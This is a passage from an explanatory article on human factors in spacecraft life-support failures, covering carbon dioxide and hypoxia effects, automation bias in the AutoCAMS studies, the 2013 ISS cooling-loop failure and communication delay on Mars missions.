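Ventilation is another difference. Scully's team brought in outside air when carbon dioxide was at 600 parts per million, but turned that supply off at the three higher levels. Other substances that people give off could have built up and lowered the scores at 1,200, although they should have done the same at 2,500 and 5,000. In experiments by Zhang that the paper cites, people performed worse with exhaled carbon dioxide and everything else people give off in the air, but not with the same amount of pure carbon dioxide. If that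 is right, losing a cabin's ventilation and air cleaning together could affect thinking more than losing carbon dioxide removal alone.

The station's air usually contains more carbon dioxide than the highest level in Satish's experiment, 1.9 mmHg. If everyone lost almost all ability to plan at that level, station crews would be in obvious difficulty every day. This rough check doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or one that fades as people adapt. These experiments exposed people for at most a working day at a time, so they cannot show what months of exposure do.

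A more recent NASA experiment, *Effects of carbon dioxide on physical and cognitive performance in a simulated spacesuit contingency scenario* (Keller, Thoolen and colleagues, 2026), tested much higher carbon dioxide levels. The researchers asked 15 healthy people to walk on a treadmill for an hour while virtual reality showed them the surface of the Moon, simulating a return to base after a spacesuit failure. Each person repeated the walk at seven levels, from 0 to 30 mmHg.

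All participants finished at every carbon dioxide level. On a test of matching numbers to symbols, the average fell about 5 percent, from 55.0 correct answers a minute with no added carbon dioxide to 52.1 at 30 mmHg. The researchers had decided beforehand that a 10 percent drop would matter, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Reaction times to a warning light did not change significantly.

These results suggest that after carbon dioxide removal failed, a crew could follow a familiar procedure well, as Apollo 13's crew did at 14.9 mmHg. They are weaker evidence about diagnosis, because matching symbols is much simpler than working out why a machine has stopped. Keller and colleagues also tested people in normal gravity for only an hour. Five of the 15 reported a headache after at least one session, so a longer repair might go worse.

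### Low oxygen is harder to notice

In Keller's experiment, people became more short of breath as carbon dioxide rose and rated their own mental performance lower. Both are useful warnings. Low oxygen often gives no such warning, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. If the oxygen supply fails while carbon dioxide removal keeps working, the crew can keep breathing comfortably as the oxygen runs down.

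Hypoxia slows thinking and weakens judgement. It can also make people cheerful and overconfident, so they may believe they are doing well while making obvious mistakes. Pilots train in low-pressure chambers partly to learn their own early symptoms, which vary from person to person.

Aviation doctors use the term "time of useful consciousness" for how long someone without extra oxygen can still act sensibly. At 18,000 feet (5,500 metres), where the air pressure is about half that at sea level, it is roughly 20 to 30 minutes. At 25,000 feet (7,600 metres), it is three to five minutes. In a 20-cubic-metre capsule with a 1-square-centimetre hole, the pressure would fall from 490 mmHg, where the station's reserve time ends, to the pressure at 25,000 feet in about nine minutes. With a hole the same size, the station's pressure would take about seven hours to fall that far.

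Crew members cannot reliably tell from how they feel whether they have enough oxygen, so they need to put on a mask or suit when the gauge reads low or the alarm sounds, even if they feel well.

Helios Airways Flight 522 crashed in 2005 after its pilots misunderstood a cabin pressure warning. They had taken off from Cyprus with the pressurisation switch set to manual, and the cabin did not pressurise as the Boeing 737 climbed. A warning horn sounded, but the pilots mistook it for the alarm for a wrong take-off setting, which made the same sound. They did not put on their oxygen masks. The captain radioed the airline's ground staff about what he thought was a cooling problem. An engineer later recalled asking him whether the pressurisation switch was set to automatic, and the captain replied by asking where to find some circuit breakers. Both pilots soon lost consciousness. The aircraft flew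 on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people aboard died.

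## Workload and lost skill when automation does the routine work

A Boeing 737 controls its own cabin pressure on a normal flight, so its pilots rarely have to think about it. A spacecraft's life support also runs automatically most of the time. This leaves operators with less to do on most days and less practice for when the automation fails. Researchers have studied both effects for decades, partly with a laboratory simulation of spacecraft life support.

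### How researchers measure workload

Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they estimate it by asking people how hard they worked, giving them a second task, or recording signals from the body.

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six scales from 0 to 100:

- *Mental demand:* how much thinking the task took
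- *Physical demand:* how much bodily effort it took
- *Temporal demand:* how rushed they felt
- *Performance:* how well they think they did, with a high score meaning badly
- *Effort:* how hard they had to work to reach that performance
- *Frustration:* how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs and say which of the two added more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times a person picks it:

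**workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15**

Many researchers average the six ratings without weighting them, but an average can hide high ratings on one or two of them. Someone who rates mental and temporal demand at 90 and everything else at 15 scores 40, the same as someone who rates all six at 40. The first person may be close to missing something, while the second probably isn't. People also rate the task from memory, so someone who overlooked a fault may remember an easy shift.

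A secondary task measures spare capacity. People do their main job while, say, pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If they respond to the light more slowly, the main job is probably taking up more of their attention. But they may neglect the main job to keep up with the light, and a task that uses the eyes and hands may reveal little about a job that mostly requires listening. A secondary task also adds work, so nobody would use one in a real emergency.

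Workload can be estimated continuously from signals in the body, without asking the person questions. During hard mental work, the heart tends to beat faster and more regularly, the pupils widen, and the brain's electrical activity changes. Fear, exercise and caffeine affect some of these signals too, and pupils respond strongly to light. Weightlessness changes the circulation, so heart rate is of little use as a measure of an astronaut's workload without a baseline from the same person in orbit.

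### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People monitor automation poorly because their attention declines over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. They also have trouble taking over, because the automation has stopped them from practising the skills they need. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform more like a beginner when returning to manual control. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant, which an operator responding to an alarm has little time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their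 shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

Suppose an operator's workload is 40 out of 100 for most of an eight-hour shift and rises to 90 for 20 minutes when something breaks. If automation cuts the routine workload to 10, the average for the shift falls from 42 to 13. The workload during the failure is still 90, and those 20 minutes may be worse than before if the operator starts them bored and unaware of what the system has been doing.

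Automation doesn't reliably lower workload even when it works, since someone still has to supervise it. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings for cars that partly drive themselves. Some researchers found that drivers' workload moved away from a suitable level, and others found that it was about the same as in manual driving.

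Bainbridge also found it ironic that designers train operators to follow written procedures, then rely on those same operators to use their intelligence to fill the gaps when the procedures don't fit. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems, which almost never need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

### A life-support system in the laboratory

The Cabin Air Management System (CAMS) lets researchers test these ideas on people supervising a simplified spacecraft. Wu and colleagues report that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer developed it as part of European Space Agency human-factors research. The developers expected people under pressure to protect their most important task and do worse on minor ones, so they included several tasks of different priority. Other researchers later added a diagnostic aid and called the result AutoCAMS.

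*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the second version, AutoCAMS 2.0. It simulates five subsystems that control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a remote capsule. Software keeps all five in range until one of nine faults occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. For example, a valve may block, leak or stick open, or a sensor may fail.

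A master alarm then comes on, and a clock shows how long the fault has lasted. The person has to find the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and meanwhile the person controls the affected subsystem by hand. If they order the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and they continue controlling the subsystem by hand until they order the right one and the simulation completes it.

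Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the person clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. The simulation can therefore log which readings each person opened. Two to four readings are enough to identify most faults. For the hardest faults, the person also has to intervene in the system and see how it responds.

The person has two secondary tasks. They have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, within five seconds of the full minute, which tests whether they remember a routine job while busy. They also have to click an icon as fast as possible when it appears, about twice a minute, supposedly to check the radio link.

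### When the aid is right

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group always worked without help. The other three each had a different version of an aid that diagnosed faults. The simplest version only gave the diagnosis. Another also listed the actions to take, which the person then carried out. The most automated version carried out the actions itself once the person approved, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale described earlier.

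All participants worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults. The three groups with an aid had it only in blocks 2 to 4. Near the end of block 4, the researchers added a seventh fault, which the aid misdiagnosed.

The aid helped when it was right. In the first block, when no group had an aid, the groups ordered the correct repair on the first attempt for 81 to 87 percent of faults. The groups later given an aid reached about 100 percent, while the group without one improved to only 91 percent.

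| What the aid did | Average time to the correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | People who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out after approval | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

As expected, the most automated aid kept oxygen in range best, since it was the only one that helped control the system. All three groups received the same diagnoses, but people with the most automated aid ordered repairs faster because they accepted the diagnoses sooner. On the hardest faults, they also checked the diagnoses less. Most opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was correct.

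The workload measures gave different results. NASA-TLX scores fell in every group during blocks 2 to 4, and fell most in the group with the most automated aid. That group also became better at remembering the carbon dioxide readings as soon as it got the aid. But the aids had no significant effect on how quickly people clicked the radio icon, so a researcher who measured only reaction time would have concluded that the aids freed no capacity.

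### When the aid is wrong

Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid (43 percent) followed its wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had told participants the aid was not perfect and warned them to check it.

The three versions did not differ significantly in how many people they misled. With only 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

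Psychologists use two terms for what may have gone wrong. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias is letting a computer's advice replace one's own weighing of the evidence. Complacency, in the sense of skipped checks, explains only part of the result. According to the log, seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

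People who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same few seconds as usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the people who missed it still looked at the readings but no longer paid attention to the numbers.

These results allow a rough estimate of when such an aid is worth having. Suppose people are right every time the aid is right, and 57 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the aid misdiagnoses a share *p* of faults, then:

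**share correct with the aid = (1 − p) + 0.57p = 1 − 0.43p**

People without an aid were right 91 percent of the time. The aid raises the overall score above that if it is wrong on less than about 21 percent of faults. In the experiment it was wrong on one fault in 19, which gives an overall score of about 98 percent.

But this assumes that the aid's errors are no more harmful than a person's. A diagnostic program is most likely to be wrong about faults its designers did not foresee, which are also the faults for which a spacecraft most needs people. For such faults, the relevant comparison is 57 percent correct with the aid and 93 percent without it. A crew could score better on average with the aid and still be worse off in the case that endangers them.

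### Whether seeing the aid fail helps

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 other students the most automated aid. Half of them saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end.

Of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (20 percent) followed its final, wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (5 percent) who had. The difference is statistically significant, but there were only 11 errors in all, so the size of the benefit of having seen a failure is uncertain. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people significantly more likely to accept the wrong one.

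The early mistake sharply reduced people's stated trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the session they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent among people who had not seen a failure. All this happened within about two hours, but an astronaut would need to stay cautious for months.

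The researchers also stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked people what they had seen. Six of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked everything. Four had opened all the right readings but could not report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. The four who misreported the readings support the idea of looking without seeing, so a log of opened displays cannot prove that someone checked a diagnosis.

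In earlier AutoCAMS studies, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid varied widely. Manzey and colleagues report 21 percent in a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, and 75 percent in another from the same year. In these studies, people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, checked its diagnoses less thoroughly than those who had.

In the experiment with the 75 percent figure, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, exposed some of their 24 participants to missed alarms during training. These participants later watched for faults more carefully and overlooked fewer of the faults that the alarm missed. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully, and they were no less likely to follow a wrong one. Crews would therefore need to practise with wrong diagnoses as well as missed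 alarms.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and were less hopeful about training. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate. In the first experiment, 43 percent of people who had been warned still followed the wrong diagnosis. In the second, experience of a failure cut the share to 5 percent.

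Their review also found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. An astronaut with a full schedule is in that position, and so is a night controller during a failure that affects several machines at once.

### When the aid disappears

In block 5 of the first experiment, everyone had to work by hand again. People who had carried out the actions themselves in blocks 2 to 4 kept oxygen in range better than they had in block 1, because they had been practising. The group whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse than in block 1. No group got worse at diagnosis, even though the aid had proposed every diagnosis for two hours. Checking its proposals apparently gave people enough practice.

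Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for lost skill weak, and point out that a laboratory study has to compress into hours a loss that would normally take months or years. Two hours is too short for an established skill to fade. The experiment shows that people fail to improve at work that software does for them.

Studies over longer periods do find that skills decline. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier research and found almost no decline immediately after training, but a decline of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and fly by hand, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's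 position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

This seems to contradict the AutoCAMS results, in which people kept their diagnostic skill but got worse at manual control. The difference may come from what the automation left people to do. AutoCAMS users had to approve each diagnosis and usually examined the evidence first. The map display showed the pilots their position, so they didn't have to work it out. If so, a diagnostic aid will preserve skill only while people actually check its diagnoses.

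Real faults would not give a crew enough practice. Even if all of the station's 1.7 urgent anomalies a year had been spread evenly across the 20 or so machines on the life-support console, each machine would have had one only about every 12 years. On a two-and-a-half-year Mars mission, a crew member could face a failed oxygen generator two years after last practising on one.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. Running actual life support by hand carries some risk, and each session takes time from a crowded schedule. A simulator on board avoids the risk to the equipment, but it can only present faults that somebody has anticipated. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar faults rather than specific responses. Such a simulator can be small enough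 to run on an ordinary computer, as AutoCAMS does. AutoCAMS also records what each person checked, so an instructor can see whether they have started checking out of habit, without paying attention.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more people depend on automation, the worse they will cope without it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a planning task. According to Manzey and colleagues, people took longer to make decisions after an automated decision aid became unavailable. The slowdown was greatest for those whose aid had proposed a decision and carried it out with their consent. Endsley and Kiris attributed the slowdown to a loss of situation awareness and manual skill, and recommended intermediate levels of automation that keep people involved.

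Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. They claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The degree of automation rises when software does more of a given step or takes on later steps, such as choosing and carrying out an action.

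A meta-analysis published in 2014 covered 18 experiments. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of automation by degree and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of results. Tau runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with a higher degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
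| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages have the expected sign, but the individual experiments varied a good deal. Workload fell with more automation in six of the 12 experiments that measured it, showed no relation in four, and rose in two. Tau compares only the order of results, so −0.34 doesn't measure how many extra seconds or errors result from a failure.

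The loss appeared much larger when software chose the action as well as analysing the situation. In experiments that included this step, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, though that figure appears to come from only two experiments, both using AutoCAMS. Li, Wickens and colleagues found one of the clearest trade-offs in another space task, controlling a simulated robotic arm.

In one experiment, people performed better without an aid if the one they had used before was more automated. Manzey and colleagues describe this 2002 AutoCAMS study by Lorenz and others, which compared an aid that only gave advice with one that carried out its plan unless the person vetoed it in time. People who had used the second aid seem to have spent the waiting time checking the diagnosis. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that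 a fixed pause before an action can be useful in itself.

### The challenge from the control room

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only 4 of its 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those used military personnel working outside their expertise. Across the four, the results for routine performance ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found a relation between it and the degree of automation.

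In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it declines. They also did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

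Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, because the software that helped crews through the procedures never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, and the software may well have helped crews deal with it. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important different readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

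They had three further objections. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight. The study also had only eight crews in each condition. With eight crews, a simple paired comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is larger than about one standard deviation, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

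The objection about the valve is the most important because it separates equipment failures from failures of the software that helps people, and a spacecraft designer has to consider both. Jamieson and Skraaning's result applies when equipment fails but the software works. Highly automated help may do no harm in that case, and may even give experts a better understanding. The AutoCAMS experiments show what happens when the help is wrong or missing. Life support could fail in either way, or in both at once if a faulty sensor misleads the software.

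Wickens and colleagues accept that most of their evidence comes from laboratories and that the effect in real work remains an open question. Experiments with pilots suggest that expertise does not fully protect people from following faulty automation. Manzey and colleagues cite a study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Compared with having no aid, the pilots made more correct decisions when it was right but did worse when it was wrong, especially if it had also recommended what to do. They followed the aid when it was wrong even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

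### What this means for a small crew

Astronauts fall somewhere between the students and the licensed operators in these studies. They have far more training and much more at stake than a student, but life support is only one of nearly twenty subjects they learn, whereas a licensed operator specialises in one plant. Wu and colleagues accept simulations with inexperienced participants as a basis for general design standards, but recommend testing a particular tool on the people who will use it. By that rule, AutoCAMS studies can justify requiring crews to practise with a faulty aid, but they can't predict how many astronauts would follow a wrong diagnosis.

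The case for more automation is stronger for a small crew than for a control room. Four people on the way to Mars cannot do the work of the 80 or more who support the station, and every task that software takes over frees time for other work. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right about experts, the crew can take this help with little downside.

If the lumberjack effect holds for astronauts, designers should be most careful about letting software choose the action. Leaving that choice to the crew may not take much longer. In AutoCAMS, people with the most automated aid ordered the right repair about 8 seconds sooner than the others. That is about 2 percent of the seven minutes a capsule crew would have with a 1-square-centimetre leak, and a negligible part of the two days the station has after losing carbon dioxide removal. The saving could be larger in real failures, which take longer to diagnose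 than those in AutoCAMS. In a fire or an ammonia leak, the crew would not have time to choose the action themselves.

A second crew member can check the first, but only if the two judge independently. If each independently had a 20 percent chance of missing a wrong diagnosis by the software, both would miss it 4 percent of the time. Two people who have read the same message on a screen are unlikely to be independent, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. When there is time, one of them could diagnose the fault from the raw readings before seeing the software's diagnosis.

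## Mission control and what communication delay takes away

One astronaut can check another's diagnosis, but a crew of four has few people to spare for this. Mission control has many more people, and each of them has much less to watch. This support depends on a radio link with almost no delay, which a crew on the way to Mars will not have.

### How mission control divides attention

Parisi, McTigue and colleagues count 22 console disciplines in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, and each is staffed around the clock. A controller who watches only the cooling loops learns their normal readings. When a failure affects several systems, the controllers can each work on their own part at the same time, while the flight director combines their findings.

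At the end of a shift, controllers brief their replacements and leave a written log. The new controller is rested and may question an explanation that the last shift had settled on. But the new controller may also lack information that the outgoing controller forgot or never noticed.

A controller can hand a question to the back rooms and keep watching the console. Engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room can also look up how a particular part was built and how it has behaved since, in records that exist only on Earth.

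Mission control also supplements the crew's attention during physical work. An astronaut in Houston, the capsule communicator (capcom), talks the crew through a procedure while controllers follow the telemetry and video. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Apollo 16. As a moonwalk ended, mission control noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness, and the capcom told the other astronaut to secure them before they snagged.

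### The jammed valve of December 2013

The cooling-loop failure of 2013 shows how this organisation works. The station's two external loops use liquid ammonia to carry heat to radiators. In each loop, a flow control valve sets the temperature by mixing cold ammonia from the radiators with warm ammonia that has bypassed them. On 11 December, the valve in loop A let in too much cold ammonia. According to NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study*, the loop's temperature fell to about −32 °C, compared with about 4 °C in normal operation.

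Software stopped the pump, which left roughly half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Wu and colleagues report six alarms in the first minute, four of which sounded on board. Controllers told the crew they were dealing with the problem, and within minutes began the procedure to restart the pump.

Other controllers began load shedding, which means turning equipment off to reduce the heat it produces. They also moved some equipment to loop B and increased that loop's flow. Even so, they had to turn off one of the two data-handling computers in the Node 2 module and three power converters. The converters supplied much of the equipment in the European and Japanese laboratories, so that equipment went off too.

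The pump restarted, but half an hour into the failure the loop was still too cold. Controllers had commanded the valve to send all the ammonia around the radiators, so the valve was evidently in the wrong position. Over the following days, they moved it through its full range in steps of 5 degrees and watched for any change in the loop. They also tried a different command path, in case the fault lay in the electronics, and stopped the pump to see how the valve behaved at low flow, but none of this freed the valve.

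Engineers also looked for ways to manage without the valve. They warmed the ammonia with heaters and tried to regulate its flow with another valve that is normally either open or closed. These efforts brought loop A back into its normal temperature range. NASA writes that managers could have put the loop back into service and waited until the next month for a repair, but they chose to immediately replace the pump module, which contained the jammed valve. According to Spaceflight Now, the station was one failure away from a much more serious problem with only loop B working.

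A separate team was planning the spacewalks while others were still trying to free the valve. NASA postponed a cargo flight to January to prioritize the repair, according to collectSPACE (2013). Rick Mastracchio and Mike Hopkins replaced the module just before Christmas, and their last spacewalk took seven and a half hours. Universe Today's *Astronauts Brave Brief Ammonia Snowstorm As They Conclude Fix To Space Station* names fellow astronauts Doug Wheelock and Aki Hoshide as capcoms for the repair. According to Parisi and colleagues, four shifts of controllers and engineers worked around the clock for 12 days on the investigation and repair.

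### The heat exchanger nobody was watching

During those first hours, the ground team missed a danger that could have been worse than the loss of cooling. Water in the heat exchanger of Columbus, the European laboratory, cooled below 0 °C. If the water had frozen and cracked the exchanger, high-pressure ammonia could have entered the cabin.

Software had routed the ammonia around this heat exchanger, and controllers had stopped the water flowing through it, believing this was correct. But very cold ammonia kept running through the bypass line and chilled the still water. The exchanger's heaters were off, and no flight rule required the ETHOS controller to turn them on.

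The systems connected to the exchanger were also divided among three consoles. In Houston, ETHOS monitored the water side and SPARTAN monitored the ammonia side. A third controller monitored the water loops inside Columbus but not the performance of the heat exchanger. No sensor measured the temperature at the exchanger's core. Brian Derkowski, who led the investigation, said of the engineers, controllers and safety staff, "We were all there and we all missed it."

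NASA's investigators found that the teams had been doing too many things at once to consider the unusual state of the whole system. They recommended better thermal models, new procedures and more training. They also wanted to upgrade a message about the exchanger's temperature from an advisory to a warning. An advisory sounds no tone, so it is easy to overlook among 30 alarms.

NASA also writes that redundancy kept the crew out of danger throughout. That is fair for the cooling, since loop B kept working, but a second loop would not have kept ammonia out of the cabin. Dividing the station among specialists protects each from overload but also creates boundaries where each may assume someone else is watching.

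### The same failure on the way to Mars

NASA researchers have worked through on paper how the 2013 failure might unfold for four astronauts on the way to Mars, with a one-way communication delay of 20 minutes. In Parisi and colleagues' scenario, two of the crew restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and the other checking. The other two have to decide which equipment to turn off and which to move to the second loop. All four are generalists, and together they must interpret more than 30 alarms in half an hour.

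The table combines the real sequence of events with the arrival times of radio signals.

| Time after the shutdown | Station, 2013 | Mars ship, 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| First minute | Controllers see the alarms and respond | The crew responds alone |
| Within minutes | Controllers begin the pump restart | Two astronauts begin the pump restart |
| 20 minutes | Controllers are shedding loads | The first alarm reaches Earth |
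| 30 minutes | Controllers see that the loop is still too cold | The crew has to see it |
| 40 minutes | Controllers are testing the valve | The earliest possible reply arrives |

Equipment overheats if the pump stays off, but running the pump while the valve is jammed open circulates dangerously cold ammonia, which may freeze a heat exchanger. An astronaut who trusts the last command sent to the valve will believe the loop is safe. Parisi and colleagues argue that to find the mistake, the crew would need engineering analyses and descriptions of how the loop works, which today are on the ground.

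Mission control could not simply do the valve tests from Earth. At minute 30, controllers would be looking at data from minute 10, and any command they sent would arrive at minute 50. The crew might have restarted or stopped the pump in the 40 minutes between. The NASA researchers therefore assume that the ground would not "command in the blind". *Decision Freshness Boundaries Under Delayed Supervision in Lunar Surface Operations* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes judging delayed instructions by their "freshness", meaning whether they are still valid when someone acts on them. On this view, advice on planning next week's spacewalk can still be valid after an hour, while an instruction to restart a pump may expire in minutes.

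The replay is an analysis of one failure, and no crew has flown it. A Mars ship might raise fewer alarms than the much larger station, or have software that groups them. But Parisi and colleagues describe their own timeline as optimistic, because the crew finds the jammed valve and restarts the pump in time. The real ground team, with all its specialists and no communication delay, overlooked the Columbus heat exchanger.

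### What each exchange costs

If the crew needs an answer from Earth, each question and reply takes twice the one-way delay, on top of the time people spend thinking and working. The time budget becomes:

**detection + diagnosis + decision + action + 2nd < time to effect**

Here *n* is the number of exchanges the crew has to wait for, and *d* is the one-way delay. At the longest Mars delay, about 22 minutes, one exchange takes 44 minutes and three take 132. In the 20-cubic-metre capsule, four people without carbon dioxide removal have about 105 minutes before the carbon dioxide level rises by 6 mmHg. Three exchanges would take nearly half an hour longer than that, even if everyone on Earth replied instantly.

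| Failure | Time available | Complete exchanges at 22 minutes each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² leak, capsule | 7 minutes | 0 |
| No carbon dioxide removal, capsule | 1.75 hours | 2 |
| 1 cm² leak, station-sized cabin | 5.5 hours | 7 |
| No oxygen supply, capsule | 6 hours | 8 |
| No carbon dioxide removal, station-sized cabin with seven people | 45 hours | 61 |

These are upper limits, since they leave no time for the repair. The capsule also understates the margin on a ship that people live in for months, which will hold more air. With 100 cubic metres and a crew of four, the carbon dioxide margin would be about 8.6 hours, enough for 11 exchanges. A small lander's margin would be closer to the capsule's.

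Controllers can avoid some of the exchanges by sending a longer message. Suppose finding a fault takes three tests, each with two possible results that determine the next test. Controllers could send seven instructions at once, one for the first test, two for the second and four for the third, and the crew would wait 44 minutes instead of 132. But ten tests would need 1,023 instructions, and controllers can only write instructions for results they have thought of. In 2013, they had not expected a restarted loop to stay cold with the valve commanded to full bypass.

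When the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, it blocks communication for nearly two weeks, according to Parisi and colleagues' review of delay research. At the station's average rate of urgent anomalies, the chance of at least one in 13 days is about 6 percent. The blackout is predictable, so controllers could postpone risky work and send up whatever the crew might need beforehand.

### Seconds of delay at the Moon

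Mission control could still diagnose a failure on a spacecraft at the Moon. Radio signals take about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, and Apollo crews had a delay of about 3 seconds. Parisi and colleagues expect 5 to 14 seconds on the Artemis surface missions because of extra delays in NASA's Deep Space Network. Three exchanges would then take at most 42 seconds.

Estimates of the delay differ. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 12 seconds each way, or 8 to 24 seconds round trip.

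A delay of seconds matters more when someone on the ground has to stop an astronaut mid-action. With a 14-second round-trip delay, the Apollo 16 straps could have snagged before the capcom's warning arrived. Delay also adds up when a procedure requires a lot of back-and-forth. After the explosion on Apollo 13, mission control believed that one fuel cell had only 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, which normally took about 20 minutes. The capcom read out a shortened procedure, the crew repeated each step back to him, and he answered their other questions in between.

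If that conversation had needed 50 exchanges (an assumed number), the delay would have added two and a half minutes at Apollo's 3 seconds per exchange, and nearly 12 minutes at 14 seconds.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that ground controllers start to lose the ability to oversee the crew's actions at a round-trip delay of 5 to 10 seconds. Somewhere between one and five minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions itself, and at around ten minutes it has to take over the immediate response entirely. In 2023 they called these thresholds notional, because there was no mission data yet on delays longer than three seconds.

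Karasinski and colleagues report that NASA's flight operations staff consider delay a lower-priority concern for lunar missions. They also cite an experiment by Hurst and others in which experts guided untrained people through ultrasound scans with a delay of 2.5 seconds each way. The images were still good enough for a diagnosis. But an open valve, unlike a misplaced ultrasound probe, might do damage before the correction arrives.

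### Testing delay on the station

The test closest to a real mission took place on the International Space Station. In *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*, Kintz and Palinkas (2016) describe how 3 astronauts and 18 mission control staff carried out ten tasks. NASA delayed voice, text and video by 50 seconds each way on four of them: weekly cleaning, spacesuit maintenance, loading rubbish into a cargo ship and replacing broken research equipment. Afterwards, participants rated their performance, communication and how they felt.

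According to Karasinski and colleagues, participants reported significantly lower well-being and poorer communication on the delayed tasks, and they linked the delay to stress and frustration. These are self-reports from one crew. The researchers balanced the tasks for how critical and unfamiliar they were, but only the cleaning task was the same with and without the delay, so the tasks themselves could explain some of the difference.

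To keep the station safe, mission managers chose a delay of only 50 seconds and ruled out tasks that might become dangerous without timely help. Telemetry still arrived in real time, so controllers always knew the current state of the equipment. A crew with a jammed valve on the way to Mars would have none of these protections. The astronauts asked for harder tests with more conversation and time pressure. One wanted a whole day of delay, to see what happens as a crew falls further behind.

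### What simulations have found

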